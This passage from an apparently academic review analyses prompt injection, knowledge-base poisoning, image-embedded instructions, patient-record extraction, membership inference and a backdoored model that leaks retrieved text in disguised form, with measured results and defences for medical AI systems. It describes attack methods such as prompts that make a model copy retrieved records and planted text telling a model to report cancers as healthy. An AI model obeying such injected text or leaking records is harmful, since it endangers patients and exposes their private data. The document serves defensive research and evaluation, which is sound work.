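The difference under indirect injection is more convincing. Severe harm occurred in 35% of rated answers from medical models and 14% of those from general models. Medical training may not be the cause, because the models also differ in age, size and how well their developers taught them to follow instructions. MedGemma-27B did better than most of the general models, and Llama 3.1 70B did about as badly as BioMistral. The unrated answers may also differ from the rated ones, for example if a model often wrote garbled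 text that the judge could not assess.

### Limits of the benchmark

The published results come from a held-out tenth of the benchmark, with 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks. These 131 attacks, run on 13 models in five configurations (no defence and four defences), account for the 8,515 judgements that the paper reports. With so few attacks of each type, one case changes a rate by about 1.5 percentage points. For Qwen-2.5 7B, the rate under indirect injection is 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.7% to 20.3%.

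Every indirect test includes a poisoned document, so the results show how often harm follows once such a document has reached the model, but not how often one would reach it in a hospital. Lee, Jang and Choi did check retrieval in pools of ten documents, and three general-purpose retrievers consistently ranked the poisoned one in the top three. In a real collection, far more documents would compete for those places.

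Indirect injection had a lower rate of severe harm than direct injection, but the two were tested on different questions. About 93% of the direct attacks came with questions about emergency triage, where a wrong answer can easily be dangerous. About 94% of the indirect attacks came with questions about guidelines and research evidence, such as whether clinicians should recommend home visits to tuberculosis patients. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that attacks in documents are less dangerous than attacks in messages. A fair comparison would test both on the same questions.

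The choice of judge matters even more. For Qwen-2.5 72B under direct injection, the main judge rated 60% of usable cases as severe, whereas two alternative judges, Qwen-2.5 32B and Mixtral 8x7B, put the rate at zero. Under indirect injection, the main judge's ranking of models correlated well with Llama 3.1 70B's (0.86, where 1 means the same order), but only weakly with Qwen-2.5 32B's (0.46, not statistically significant). Two physicians agreed on whether an answer was severe in 97.3% of 300 cases, which supports the severity scale but doesn't validate the automated judge.

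### What MPIB's defences changed

The benchmark includes four defences, which Lee, Jang and Choi regard as diagnostic tools, not products ready for a clinic. The *instruction hierarchy* is a system-prompt instruction to prioritise the operator's instructions over retrieved text. The *input guard* rewrites the user's message to keep the clinical question and remove commands. The *context sanitiser* cleans retrieved documents in a similar way. The *combination* runs the guard and the sanitiser together, and adjusts how strongly it sanitises based on what the guard found. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, does the rewriting.

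The table gives simple averages over the 13 models. The changes are the numbers of models whose rate of severe harm was lower, equal or higher with a defence than without one. As in the main results, unrated answers count as severe.

| Defence | Direct: severe harm | Direct: lower / equal / higher | Indirect: severe harm | Indirect: lower / equal / higher | Benign questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
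| None | 80% | | 28% | | 9.6% |
| Instruction hierarchy | 80% | 7 / 0 / 6 | 27% | 5 / 0 / 8 | 11.5% |
| Input guard | 69% | 13 / 0 / 0 | 26% | 6 / 3 / 4 | 9.8% |
| Context sanitiser | 80% | 0 / 13 / 0 | 25% | 8 / 3 / 2 | 9.6% |
| Combination | 73% | 9 / 1 / 3 | 24% | 9 / 2 / 2 | 11.6% |

The input guard was the most dependable defence against direct injection. It lowered the rate of severe harm in every model, but never below 50.7%. When the attack was in a document, the guard increased moderate-or-worse outcomes in all 13 models, by about 4.6 points on average. The user's question contained no attack in those cases, so rewriting it could only preserve or lose information.

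The guard also removed relevant details when it rewrote direct attacks. In 14 cases, Llama 3.1 8B answered safely without the guard and harmfully with it, because the guard had removed the description of the patient and left the attacker's command. In the same analysis, the model refused 42 benign or borderline questions once a defence was in place.

The instruction hierarchy had no consistent effect. Under indirect injection, it reduced severe harm from 26.6% to 10.9% in MedGemma-27B and from 7.8% to 1.6% in Qwen-2.5 72B, but moderate-or-worse outcomes rose from 57.8% to 75.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. Meditron-70B's refusals of benign questions rose from 16.0% to 33.3%, which would be unacceptable to a clinician asking ordinary questions.

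The context sanitiser can't affect direct attacks because they contain no document to clean. Against indirect attacks, it helped some models, including Meditron-70B (from 53.1% to 42.2%), did nothing for three, and was followed by more severe harm in MMed-Llama (from 64.1% to 75.0%). A sanitiser that looks for commands would leave false claims in place, which would explain the limited benefit if many of the poisoned documents contain such claims. The combination had the lowest average under indirect injection, but was less effective than the input guard alone under direct injection and caused more refusals.

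In July 2026, the team added three newer models, with the same judge and test cases:

| Model | Direct, no defence: severe harm | Direct, input guard: severe harm | Indirect: severe harm | Indirect: moderate or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7% | 50.7% | 0% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.1% | 50.7% | 0% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.1% | 64.2% | 4.7% | 53.1% |

Encouragingly, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no severe harm under indirect injection, though with no cases among 64, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The moderate errors are harder to interpret because the judge classed 81.2% of GPT-5.5's answers as refusals and also rated 40.6% as at least moderately harmful, so at least 14 of the 64 answers were both. The judge may have considered some refusals misleading because they withheld advice that the genuine evidence supported.

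### Fabricated evidence in the user's message

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025, *JAMA Network Open*) reported very high success rates for prompt injection attacks. In this controlled simulation without human participants, software added the attacker's text to the patient's message before the message reached the model. The study did not use retrieval.

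The main experiment tested three small commercial models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) in 12 scenarios. Each model went through each scenario three times with the attack and three times without it, for a total of 216 dialogues. The attack came at the third of six turns. In the milder scenarios, it was adapted to the patient's situation and promoted a product such as red ginseng. In the most dangerous ones, it included invented meta-analyses or guideline extracts, so the model received both a false claim and an instruction.

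At the next turn, the models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. GPT-4o mini and Gemini gave it every time. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 dialogues and refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. By the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the 108 dialogues.

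The 94.4% success rate includes recommendations that differ widely in seriousness. Red ginseng accounts for 45 of the 102 successes, although two of the red ginseng scenarios involved cancer or bleeding. The paper reports success rates of 91.7% for extremely harmful scenarios and 93.3% for highly harmful ones, but its list of scenarios suggests that the two labels are swapped.

Lee, Jun and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on larger models, using code in the user's browser to add hidden text to the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four. No model recommended it in the controls. Five attempts at one scenario are too few to compare the models, but they show that this attack worked on leading systems of October 2025. An attacker who controls the browser could also change the displayed answer without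 involving the model. The result matters more for retrieval if an invented guideline is as effective in a document as in a message, which the experiment did not test.

### Instructions written into medical images

An attacker can also put text in an image, where a vision-language model can read it. This requires no calculation, unlike the perturbations described earlier, which change the image's embedding.

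Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, collected images of 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides. The researchers told each model to describe the organ but report it as healthy. They placed this instruction in the text prompt, in the image or in an earlier image in the conversation. Instructions in images appeared as large, clear text, low-contrast text or very small text. A physician checked whether each answer mentioned the cancer.

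Across 594 attacks on four models from 2024, the share of cancers missed rose sharply:

| Model | Missed without an attack | Missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The study defines attack success as the increase in missed cancers, since the models missed many without any attack. GPT-4o missed 89% of cancers under attack, but the attack's success rate was 67%. Hiding the text made little difference to GPT-4o and Reka Core. For Claude 3 Opus, low-contrast text reduced the miss rate from 69% to 14%, perhaps because the model often failed to read the words. Attacks through an earlier image worked less well overall.

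Two simple defences mostly failed. One reminded the model to follow high ethical standards, and the other had a second copy of the model look for malicious content and correct the first answer. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet benefited significantly, with successful attacks falling from 64.8% to 27.8% after the ethical reminder. Clusmann and colleagues didn't use retrieval, but similar text could reach the generator through an image stored in a knowledge base, if the system passes on the image along with its report.

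Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, ran a comparable test on video in February 2026, also without retrieval. They used 100 short surgical and endoscopic clips, with tasks such as spotting bleeding, a polyp or a needle left in the patient. Much of the inserted text was a false statement and not a command. For instance, an overlay designed to look like the output of a detection system reported that there was no bleeding. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks:

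| Model | No attack | False text in the prompt | Overlay throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Even an overlay in only the first frame lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy from 65% to 44%. The researchers also disguised the text as an equipment readout on ten clips with bleeding. Accuracy for o4-mini-high was 50%, the same as with the obvious overlay, while the disguised text affected both Gemini models less. A surgeon might not notice such a readout because it looks like what the screen normally shows.

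Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. With the overlay present, it raised Qwen's accuracy on bleeding from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The false text also made the models' descriptions of blood flow and quantity less accurate, not just their final answers. This makes it harder to detect an attack by comparing a model's reasoning with its conclusion, since both may be wrong in the same way. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes a related test on clinical notes and medical images, in which a judge reads the model's verbalised thoughts as well as its answer to see whether the thoughts reveal an injection that the answer does not.

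Software that reads text in images could flag unexpected words before the image reaches the model. It would need to allow for legitimate text, such as side markers on X-rays and measurements on ultrasound screens. A filter that looked only for commands would miss a false equipment reading.

### Teaching models to separate instructions from data

The simplest defences mark retrieved text as data. Spotlighting, one of the methods reviewed in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026), transforms documents before they enter the prompt so that the model doesn't mistake them for the operator's instructions. Because a model can ignore such marking, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests research into stronger separation, such as non-executable data blocks and outside software that controls which content may authorise an action.

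Other methods train the model to resist injected instructions. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains the model to follow only the instruction channel. SecAlign shows the model pairs of answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys an injected command, and trains it to prefer the answer that does the user's task. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches the model to prioritise instructions from more trusted sources, whereas MPIB's defence of the same name only adds wording to the prompt.

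A hospital that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) raises this objection to StruQ, which requires both retraining and a changed interface. The hospital also can't assume that the developer has solved the problem. A benchmark cited in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that open models scored roughly half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. DataFilter, another defence, doesn't require retraining the generator. It reads the user's request together with each document, then removes injected text and keeps the rest.

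Researchers disagree about how well models can separate instructions from data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention of these attacks is impossible in current architectures. It argues that the model converts instructions and documents into the same kind of embedding, which does not record which was which. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overrefusal*, argue that models distinguish instructions from data internally. Their detector, AEGIS, checks for signs of malicious instructions at several depths of the network and combines the results. They report that it outperforms earlier detectors.

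The two findings can both be true, because a proof that no defence is perfect does not rule out a detector that catches most attacks.

### Combining several filters

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, placed checks at three points in the pipeline:

1. Before retrieval, the software compares the user's message with known attack patterns and runs it through a trained classifier.
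2. When it assembles the prompt, it scans each retrieved passage for commands and labels every part as coming from the operator, the knowledge base or the user. The prompt tells the model that only the operator can set the rules.
3. Before showing the answer, it looks for leaked instructions, harmful content and departures from the chatbot's usual manner.

The tests used a customer-support chatbot with 500 documents and three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Of the 284 attacks, 100 came through documents. An attack succeeded if the chatbot broke its rules, revealed its confidential instructions or produced unsafe content.

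| Active layers | Attack success | Harmless questions blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Input check | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Prompt labels and passage scan | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output check | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Input and output checks | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The layers clearly complement one another, though less than the paper claims. It states that their combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects, but the separate reductions add up to 79.6 points and the combined reduction is 60.1. A fairer comparison assumes that each layer stops the same share of whatever attacks remain:

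$$71.4\%\times\frac{44.2}{71.4}\times\frac{51.8}{71.4}\times\frac{38.6}{71.4}\approx17.3\%$$

The observed 11.3% is somewhat better than this. Adding the second layer to the other two reduced false alarms from 6.9% to 4.8%, which is more puzzling. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the second layer removes attacks before they reach the output check, but that can't explain fewer false alarms on harmless questions, which contain no attacks. The difference is about five of the 224 harmless questions.

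The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the defence. Many test attacks were paraphrases of others in the collection, and the paper describes no step to prevent versions of the same attack from appearing in both the training and test data. The classifier may therefore have been trained on attacks very similar to those it was tested on.

Of the 32 attacks that got through all three layers, 12 used wording that the input check did not recognise. Another eight were implicit instructions in documents, such as a remark at the end of an answer page suggesting a different style of reply. The passage scan missed these because it looked for explicit commands. A forged editor's note in a medical abstract would be at least as hard to catch. The output check might not help, since a polite answer with the wrong dose breaks none of its rules.

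## Leakage of patient records from the knowledge base

An attacker may want to read the knowledge base rather than change it. The generator can repeat any text that the retriever passes to it, so if the collection holds case notes or past X-rays with their reports, a user may receive text about someone else. This can happen without an attack. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks a medical assistant about the side effects of radiation therapy and gets details from a patient's file.

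In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that retrieval protects a model's training data but exposes the medical dialogues it retrieves. They sent 5,000 prompts to GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small model whose training data included company emails, and obtained 245 email addresses from that data. When the system also retrieved medical dialogues, they obtained two. Retrieval had seemed a safer way to use sensitive data than training on it, and *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024) cites a proposal to train models on low-risk data and keep high-risk data in an external store.

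Researchers study two kinds of attack on a knowledge base of patient records. In extraction, the attacker gets the system to output records from the knowledge base. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record or scan and tests whether the knowledge base includes it.

### Extracting medical dialogues

An extraction attack has to influence both the retriever and the generator:

1. The attacker writes a message in two parts. One part resembles the records the attacker wants, for instance by naming a disease, and the other tells the model to reproduce the material it has received.
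2. The retriever returns the records closest to the message.
3. The generator copies some or all of them into its answer.
4. The attacker saves the copied text and repeats the process with a different first part.

Zeng and colleagues tried this on HealthCareMagic, a public collection of about 200,000 dialogues between patients and doctors. They sent 250 prompts about particular diseases, and the retriever returned two dialogues for each ($k=2$). A dialogue counted as copied if the answer repeated at least 20 tokens from it verbatim.

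| Generator | Different dialogues retrieved | Prompts that led to copying | Copied dialogues about the chosen disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 445 | 118 of 250 | 89 |
| Llama 2 13B | 445 | 54 of 250 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 445 | 183 of 250 | 148 |

When the first part of the message was random web text, 38% to 46% of prompts still led to copying. The attacks reached 148 of the 200,000 dialogues, or less than 0.1%. This share is small mainly because the attack used only 250 prompts, which can return at most 500 dialogues at $k=2$.

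Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-Thief*, automated the last step. For each piece of text their software recovers, a small language model writes ten guesses at what comes before or after it. The software then searches with these guesses, which tend to resemble neighbouring records. With GPT-4, Qwen2-72B and GLM-4-Plus as generators, 200 queries recovered 51% to 57% of a HealthCareMagic sample, against 17% to 23% for the method from *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*. Jiang and colleagues also built test applications with the same public data on two commercial platforms, and recovered 77% on OpenAI's GPTs and 83% on ByteDance's Coze.

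These percentages are much higher than Zeng and colleagues' because the sample was divided into only 100 chunks. In the local tests the retriever returned three chunks per query, so 200 queries could have returned every chunk six times. The same number of queries would expose a far smaller share of the records at a hospital with a million notes.

The type of text also mattered. RAG-Thief recovered 69% to 79% of the opening chapters of a Harry Potter novel, where each chunk continues the last, but less of the unrelated medical dialogues in HealthCareMagic. Successive notes about one patient refer back to each other, so a real hospital record may be easier to extract than these dialogues.

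*ALDEN* (2026) reports a stronger attack that estimates how the hidden data are distributed and uses that estimate to choose its queries. The attack needs a dedicated graphics processor to generate each query, and its tests did not include systems with built-in defences.

### Extracting radiology images

Some newer systems answer with an image, for example to show a doctor a comparable scan. *Beyond Text* (2025) examined whether such systems copy stored medical images, and Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026), in *Walking the Embedding Space*, measured how many an attacker could collect. The system they attacked held 79,793 radiology images from open-access publications. The attacker had a separate set of radiology images and combined each with one recovered from the system, which moved the search towards unreached parts of the collection. The submitted image contained the command to copy,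 so a filter that reads only the user's text would miss it.

Jica and colleagues sent 2,500 queries with each of two generators and compared the output with the stored images in three ways:

| Generator | Different images retrieved | Copies by matching local details | Copies by perceptual hash | Copies by matching pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumina | 999 | 611 | 332 | 103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 909 | 593 | 404 | 264 |

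The abstract's headline figure of 611 recognisable copies comes from the least reliable of the three tests, which also reported a match for one or two in every ten pairs of different images. The other two tests had almost no such false matches, so a few hundred copies is a safer estimate. The attack retrieved just over 1% of the collection and found new items less often as it went on.

### Testing whether a patient's scan is in the collection

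Membership inference starts with a scan the attacker already holds. If the collection contains an identical image, that image will normally rank first. The attacker then asks a question the generator can answer correctly only if it received the stored copy.

In *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?*, Al-Lawati and Wang (2026) used the simplest version of the attack, asking the model whether the submitted image matched any of the retrieved ones. They tested 1,000 radiology images, half of which they had added to a collection of 2,000. In a second experiment, they submitted the added images and asked for the captions stored with them.

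| Generator | "Yes" answers that were correct | Stored images detected | Captions reproduced exactly | Captions reproduced exactly, without re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 100% | 81% | 45% | 78% |
| Cosmos-Reason1 7B | 99.7% | 91% | 38% | 54% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 99.2% | 82% | 41% | 67% |

A "yes" would be less certain in practice than in the test, where half the images were in the collection. If an attacker tested 10,000 scans of which only 100 were stored, then at Cosmos-Reason1's rates the model would detect 91 of the 100 and wrongly report about 27 of the other 9,900 as stored. About 77% of its "yes" answers would be correct.

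The caption attack is the more serious of the two because someone who finds or steals an unlabelled scan could use it to obtain the diagnosis or other details stored with it. In larger collections, of up to 10,000 images, the models reproduced fewer captions exactly because the right image competed with more images like it.

An attacker can also avoid asking about the collection at all. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *MrM*, hid objects in a photograph and asked the system what was missing, repeating each question until the answer was right. If the collection holds the original photograph, the generator can see the hidden object and needs fewer tries. With a chance $p$ of success on each try, $K$ hidden objects take an average of $K/p$ tries, with a standard deviation of

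$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{K(1-p)}}{p}$$

For example, if $p$ is 0.8 for stored images, five objects take 6.25 tries on average, with a standard deviation of 1.25. An image that takes ten tries is three standard deviations above the average, so the attacker concludes that it is probably not stored. The tests used everyday photographs, and the method might work less well on chest X-rays, because a model can predict that a hidden area contains a rib or part of the heart without access to the original.

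The same paper describes similar attacks for text. Some blank out words in a document and check whether the system fills them in, and others ask questions that the document would answer.

The information an attacker gains from a positive result depends on the collection. If it covers every patient of a large hospital, the attacker learns only that the person was treated there, but if it belongs to an HIV clinic, the attacker learns a probable diagnosis. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), which concerns models trained on health records, argues that detecting membership is not always a privacy risk in itself, because the attacker must already know a good deal about the person. An attack that needed only a few facts would be far more worrying.

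### How leaked records help an attacker plant false ones

Yang and colleagues claim that M3Att's attacker could get a sample of the knowledge base by querying the system, and they cite work by Zeng, Jiang and others as support. But the attacks by Zeng and Jiang recover text, while M3Att needs images. Jica and colleagues recovered images, but only from systems that return them.

M3Att also needs at least 2,000 images (50 for each of its 40 clusters), but Jica and colleagues' 2,500 queries produced at most 611 copies. An attacker would probably find it easier to use a public X-ray collection, though it might differ from the hospital's own.

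Leaked text would also show an attacker how the hospital words its reports, so the attacker could forge one that looks normal. It might reveal topics on which the collection has few genuine passages to compete with a planted one. Membership inference could also tell the attacker whether the system has indexed a planted pair, since the attacker has an exact copy of it.

### Limiting what the retriever may search

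*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) groups defences by whether they reject suspicious questions, restrict retrieval or control the answer. Access control is a way to restrict retrieval. Before each search, the software checks which records the user may read and searches only those. The generator never receives the other records, so it can't copy them into an answer, however the attacker words the request.

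Whether the system applies permissions before or after retrieval affects the quality of the answer. If it retrieves five notes and then removes four that the doctor is not allowed to read, the generator is left with one, although the collection may hold many other permitted notes. If the system applies the permissions first, the retriever can fill all five places with permitted notes. The operator also has to apply the same permissions to saved answers, or one user may receive an answer based on records that only another user is allowed to read.

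Access control suits a system that answers questions about a doctor's own patients. It is harder to apply to a system that finds similar X-rays, because that system is meant to show the doctor other people's cases. Access control also doesn't protect against an attacker who has stolen an account with wide access.

Operators can also set a minimum similarity for retrieval. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, a higher minimum reduced leakage but could also make the answers worse. Al-Lawati and Wang found a similar trade-off with re-ranking by image and text. The table above shows that re-ranking reduced caption leakage, but it did this largely by dropping the matching pair, which reached the generator in 60% of cases instead of 100%. A doctor looking for the patient's own earlier scan would have lost it just as often.

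### Checking questions and answers

Telling the generator to keep records private seems to offer little protection. Al-Lawati and Wang added an instruction to refuse questions about the retrieved examples, and none of their three models followed it. They then had five other models screen the attack prompts. GPT-5.2 and Llama Guard 4 flagged the request for a caption as unsafe, GPT-5.1 flagged it as suspicious, and GPT-4o and Qwen3Guard let it through. None of the five flagged the membership question, which resembles an ordinary request to compare images.

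A check on the answer can look for text copied from the knowledge base. *RAG Security and Privacy* defines a verbatim leak as an answer $y$ that contains a sensitive passage $s$ in full:

$$\exists\, s\in S:\ s\subseteq y$$

where $S$ is the sensitive part of the collection. Software that applied this definition literally would miss most of what RAG-Thief extracted. The recovered dialogues differed from the originals by one to three characters in a hundred, mainly in punctuation, and a single added comma is enough to break an exact match. A practical check therefore has to look for near-copies and shorter overlaps. It also has to allow quotations from guidelines, which clinicians need in order to verify the answer.

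Rewording gets around such checks, and generators often paraphrase even without an attacker's help. *RAGLeak* (2026) shows how an attacker can evade the checks deliberately by tampering with the model before the hospital installs it. When the model receives a secret signal, it outputs the retrieved medical text in a disguised form that the attacker can decode. A copy check can't stop membership inference either, since the model may reveal that a record is in the knowledge base by answering only "yes".

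Summarising records before passing them to the generator has given mixed results. Zeng and colleagues found that summaries in new words cut leakage by about half when the attacker searched at random, but helped little when the attacker wanted specific information, because a good summary keeps the relevant details. *RAG-CT* (2026) found only marginal reductions from summarising and rephrasing. It also reports that a filter that partly stopped one attack, RAG-Thief, had little effect on another, Pirate.

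Limiting the number of queries per account would slow extraction, which took hundreds or thousands of queries in these studies, but it would do less against the simplest membership test, which needs only one query.

### Removing identities from the records

De-identification removes names, addresses, record numbers and similar details before indexing. It makes a leaked note less harmful, but the remaining facts may still point to one person. Suppose a hospital has 50,000 patients, and a note gives the patient's sex, year of birth and a diagnosis that one patient in 500 has. If half the patients are of that sex and one in 80 was born in that year, the expected number who fit all three is

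$$50{,}000\times\frac12\times\frac1{80}\times\frac1{500}\approx0.6$$

This assumes that the three facts are unrelated. Someone who knows that a neighbour with these characteristics attends the hospital could probably pick out the neighbour's note and read the rest of it. *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (2025) adds that a system may combine several records and reveal something that none of them states alone. An attacker can start with general questions and narrow them down to one case.

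Image-report pairs have a further weakness, because the image itself can identify the patient. An attacker with a named copy of a patient's scan can submit it and ask for the stored caption, as in Al-Lawati and Wang's test. Removing the name from the caption does not help, since the attacker already knows whose scan it is. Al-Lawati and Wang found that altering the stored images made the attack harder. Rotation worked best, reducing exact caption matches by up to 72%, but a rotated X-ray would probably also match a new patient's upright X-ray less well.

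De-identification can also remove information that a doctor needs. Without dates, for example, a note may no longer show whether a rash appeared before or after the patient started a drug.

### Synthetic records and differential privacy

*Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (2024) proposes replacing the real collection with synthetic records, so that an attacker who extracts one does not obtain a real patient's file. The protection fails if the software that writes the records copies an unusual case too closely. A synthetic case is also not evidence that any patient responded to a treatment in the way it describes, so synthetic records may be good enough to show how doctors usually phrase advice but are a poor basis for judging a rare side effect.

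Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. It requires the system to add enough randomness that its answers would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. For two collections $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of possible answers $O$,

$$P[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in O]$$

where $M$ is the system and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the protection. A smaller $\varepsilon$ is stricter. This directly limits membership inference, because one answer can multiply the attacker's odds by at most $e^\varepsilon$. If the attacker starts with a 50% belief that a record is in the collection and $\varepsilon=1$, the answer can raise that belief to at most 73%.

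The privacy guarantee weakens with each question. In the simplest calculation, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so 100 answers at $\varepsilon=0.1$ give a total of 10. The odds could then change by a factor of up to about 22,000, so the guarantee offers hardly any protection. To keep it useful, an operator must limit the number of questions or add more randomness to each answer.

Differential privacy also conflicts with the reason for retrieving individual cases. If hundreds of records describe the same reaction to a drug, the system can report it without relying much on any one of them. If only one patient has had the reaction, the answer must be nearly the same whether or not that patient's record is in the collection, so the doctor is unlikely to learn about the reaction.

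## What measured attack rates say about the risk to patients

Most success rates reported so far cover only one or two steps of an attack. A planted document can lead to a wrong treatment only if it gets into the knowledge base, the retriever returns it for someone's question, the generator gives a harmful answer because of it, and everyone who sees the answer misses the error.

### Multiplying the stages

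For a single question, the chance that all four happen is

$$P=P(A)\times P(R\mid A)\times P(H\mid A,R)\times P(U\mid A,R,H)$$

where $A$ means that the document gets in, $R$ that the retriever returns it, $H$ that the answer is harmful and $U$ that the error goes uncaught. The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

Suppose an attacker plants a false maximum dose, and a pharmacist asks about that drug. The numbers below are invented:

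| Step | Vetted guideline collection | Open web search |
|---|---|---|
| The document gets in | 1% | 80% |
| The retriever returns it | 30% | 90% |
| The generator gives a harmful answer | 90% | 90% |
| No one catches the error | 20% | 70% |
| All four | 0.05% | 45% |

A laboratory test of the generator alone would measure a 90% attack success rate for both systems, but the overall risk is about one in 1,850 for the first and almost one in two for the second.

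A low average can hide a serious incident, because one planted document affects every question about the drug. If staff ask the vetted system 10,000 such questions, the expected number of uncaught harmful answers is 5.4. That average combines a 99% chance that the document never gets in and causes none with a 1% chance that it gets in and causes about 540. The attacker can also keep trying with new documents. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting in, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 will.

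Filling in the formula with the highest retrieval rate from one study and the highest answer rate from another would be a mistake, because the steps affect one another and the result would describe an attack that no one has tested. In *Vis-Poison* (2026), a test on everyday photographs, the retriever returned a planted image in 57% to 88% of attempts, but the attack changed the final answer in only about 40% to 65%. *ToxicRAG* (2026) found that PoisonedRAG's planted texts often ranked higher than those of a rival attack, yet changed fewer answers.

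### What the main studies measured

The table shows which steps each study tested. "Combined" means that the experiment included the step, but its main result does not measure that step separately from the next one.

| Study | Getting in | Retrieval | Answer | Definition of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues (PoisonedRAG) | Assumed | Measured | Measured | The attacker's answer appears in the output |
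| Xian and colleagues | Assumed | Measured | Not tested | The planted document ranks in the top two |
| Jiao and colleagues (GuardRAG) | Assumed | Combined | Measured | The attacker's answer appears in the output |
| Zuo and colleagues (MedThreatRAG) | Assumed | Combined | Measured | No threshold; fall in F1 score |
| Yang and colleagues (M3Att) | Assumed | Measured | Measured | A planted pair reaches the top-k; separately, fall in task scores |
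| Shang and colleagues (Medusa) | Assumed access to the patient's image | Combined | Measured | The report indicates the target disease |
| Amirshahi and colleagues | Assumed | Assumed in the main tests | Measured | No attack threshold; share of answers that agree with medical consensus |
| Lee, Jang and Choi (MPIB) | Assumed | Assumed in the main tests | Measured | The answer reaches a set clinical severity |

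None of these studies measured how often an outsider could get material into a working hospital system, or how often a clinician would act on the resulting answer. Only MPIB defines a successful attack by how seriously the answer could harm a patient.

Attack success rates from different studies can't be ranked against each other, even when the studies use the same questions. On Natural Questions, Kumar and colleagues found that attacks on undefended dense retrievers succeeded 3% to 10% of the time, while Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found the attacker's answer in 64% to 92% of outputs. Kumar and colleagues planted rewritten versions of genuine passages, but Dahal and Xiong used PoisonedRAG passages written for the questions they asked. Some of Kumar and colleagues' tests also had as few as 33 questions that could be attacked, and the success rate was lower with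 20% poisoning than with 10%.

Measured attack rates also depend on the scoring rule. Jiao and colleagues count an attack as successful if the output contains the attacker's answer, and a response as accurate if it contains the correct answer. By these rules, "One source gives 400 mg, but the maximum is 40 mg" is both a successful attack and a correct answer, even though a physician might well consider it the best answer available.

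### Errors that defences introduce or hide

Dahal and Xiong tested how much one can learn about a defence from a success rate. They had Llama 3 8B answer each question four times, with and without planted passages, each with and without a defence. The attacker's chosen answer also stayed the same, so they could see which answers the defence had changed.

Let $P_d$ be the share of questions for which the defence removes the attacker's answer, and $J$ the share for which the attacker's answer appears only when the defence is on. The net reduction is

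$$N=P_d-J$$

Comparing the success rates before and after adding a defence gives only the net change, $N$. For example, a defence that removes 20 errors and introduces 20 others has the same $N$ as one that does nothing.

This happened with an adapted version of TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages and has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining ones and its own knowledge. With one planted passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions, it removed the attacker's answer from 20 outputs and added it to 20 others, so 60 outputs contained that answer both with and without the defense. Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 pairs of answers and confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the additions. In the other 14 additions, the model mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it.

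They also had GPT-4o mini judge whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. The table gives both counts for the 100 HotpotQA questions, with mentions first and endorsements second:

| Defence | One planted passage | Five planted passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 / 35 | 96 / 77 |
| Keyword method adapted from RobustRAG | 60 / 34 | 91 / 58 |
| Instruction to be cautious | 72 / 61 | 94 / 76 |
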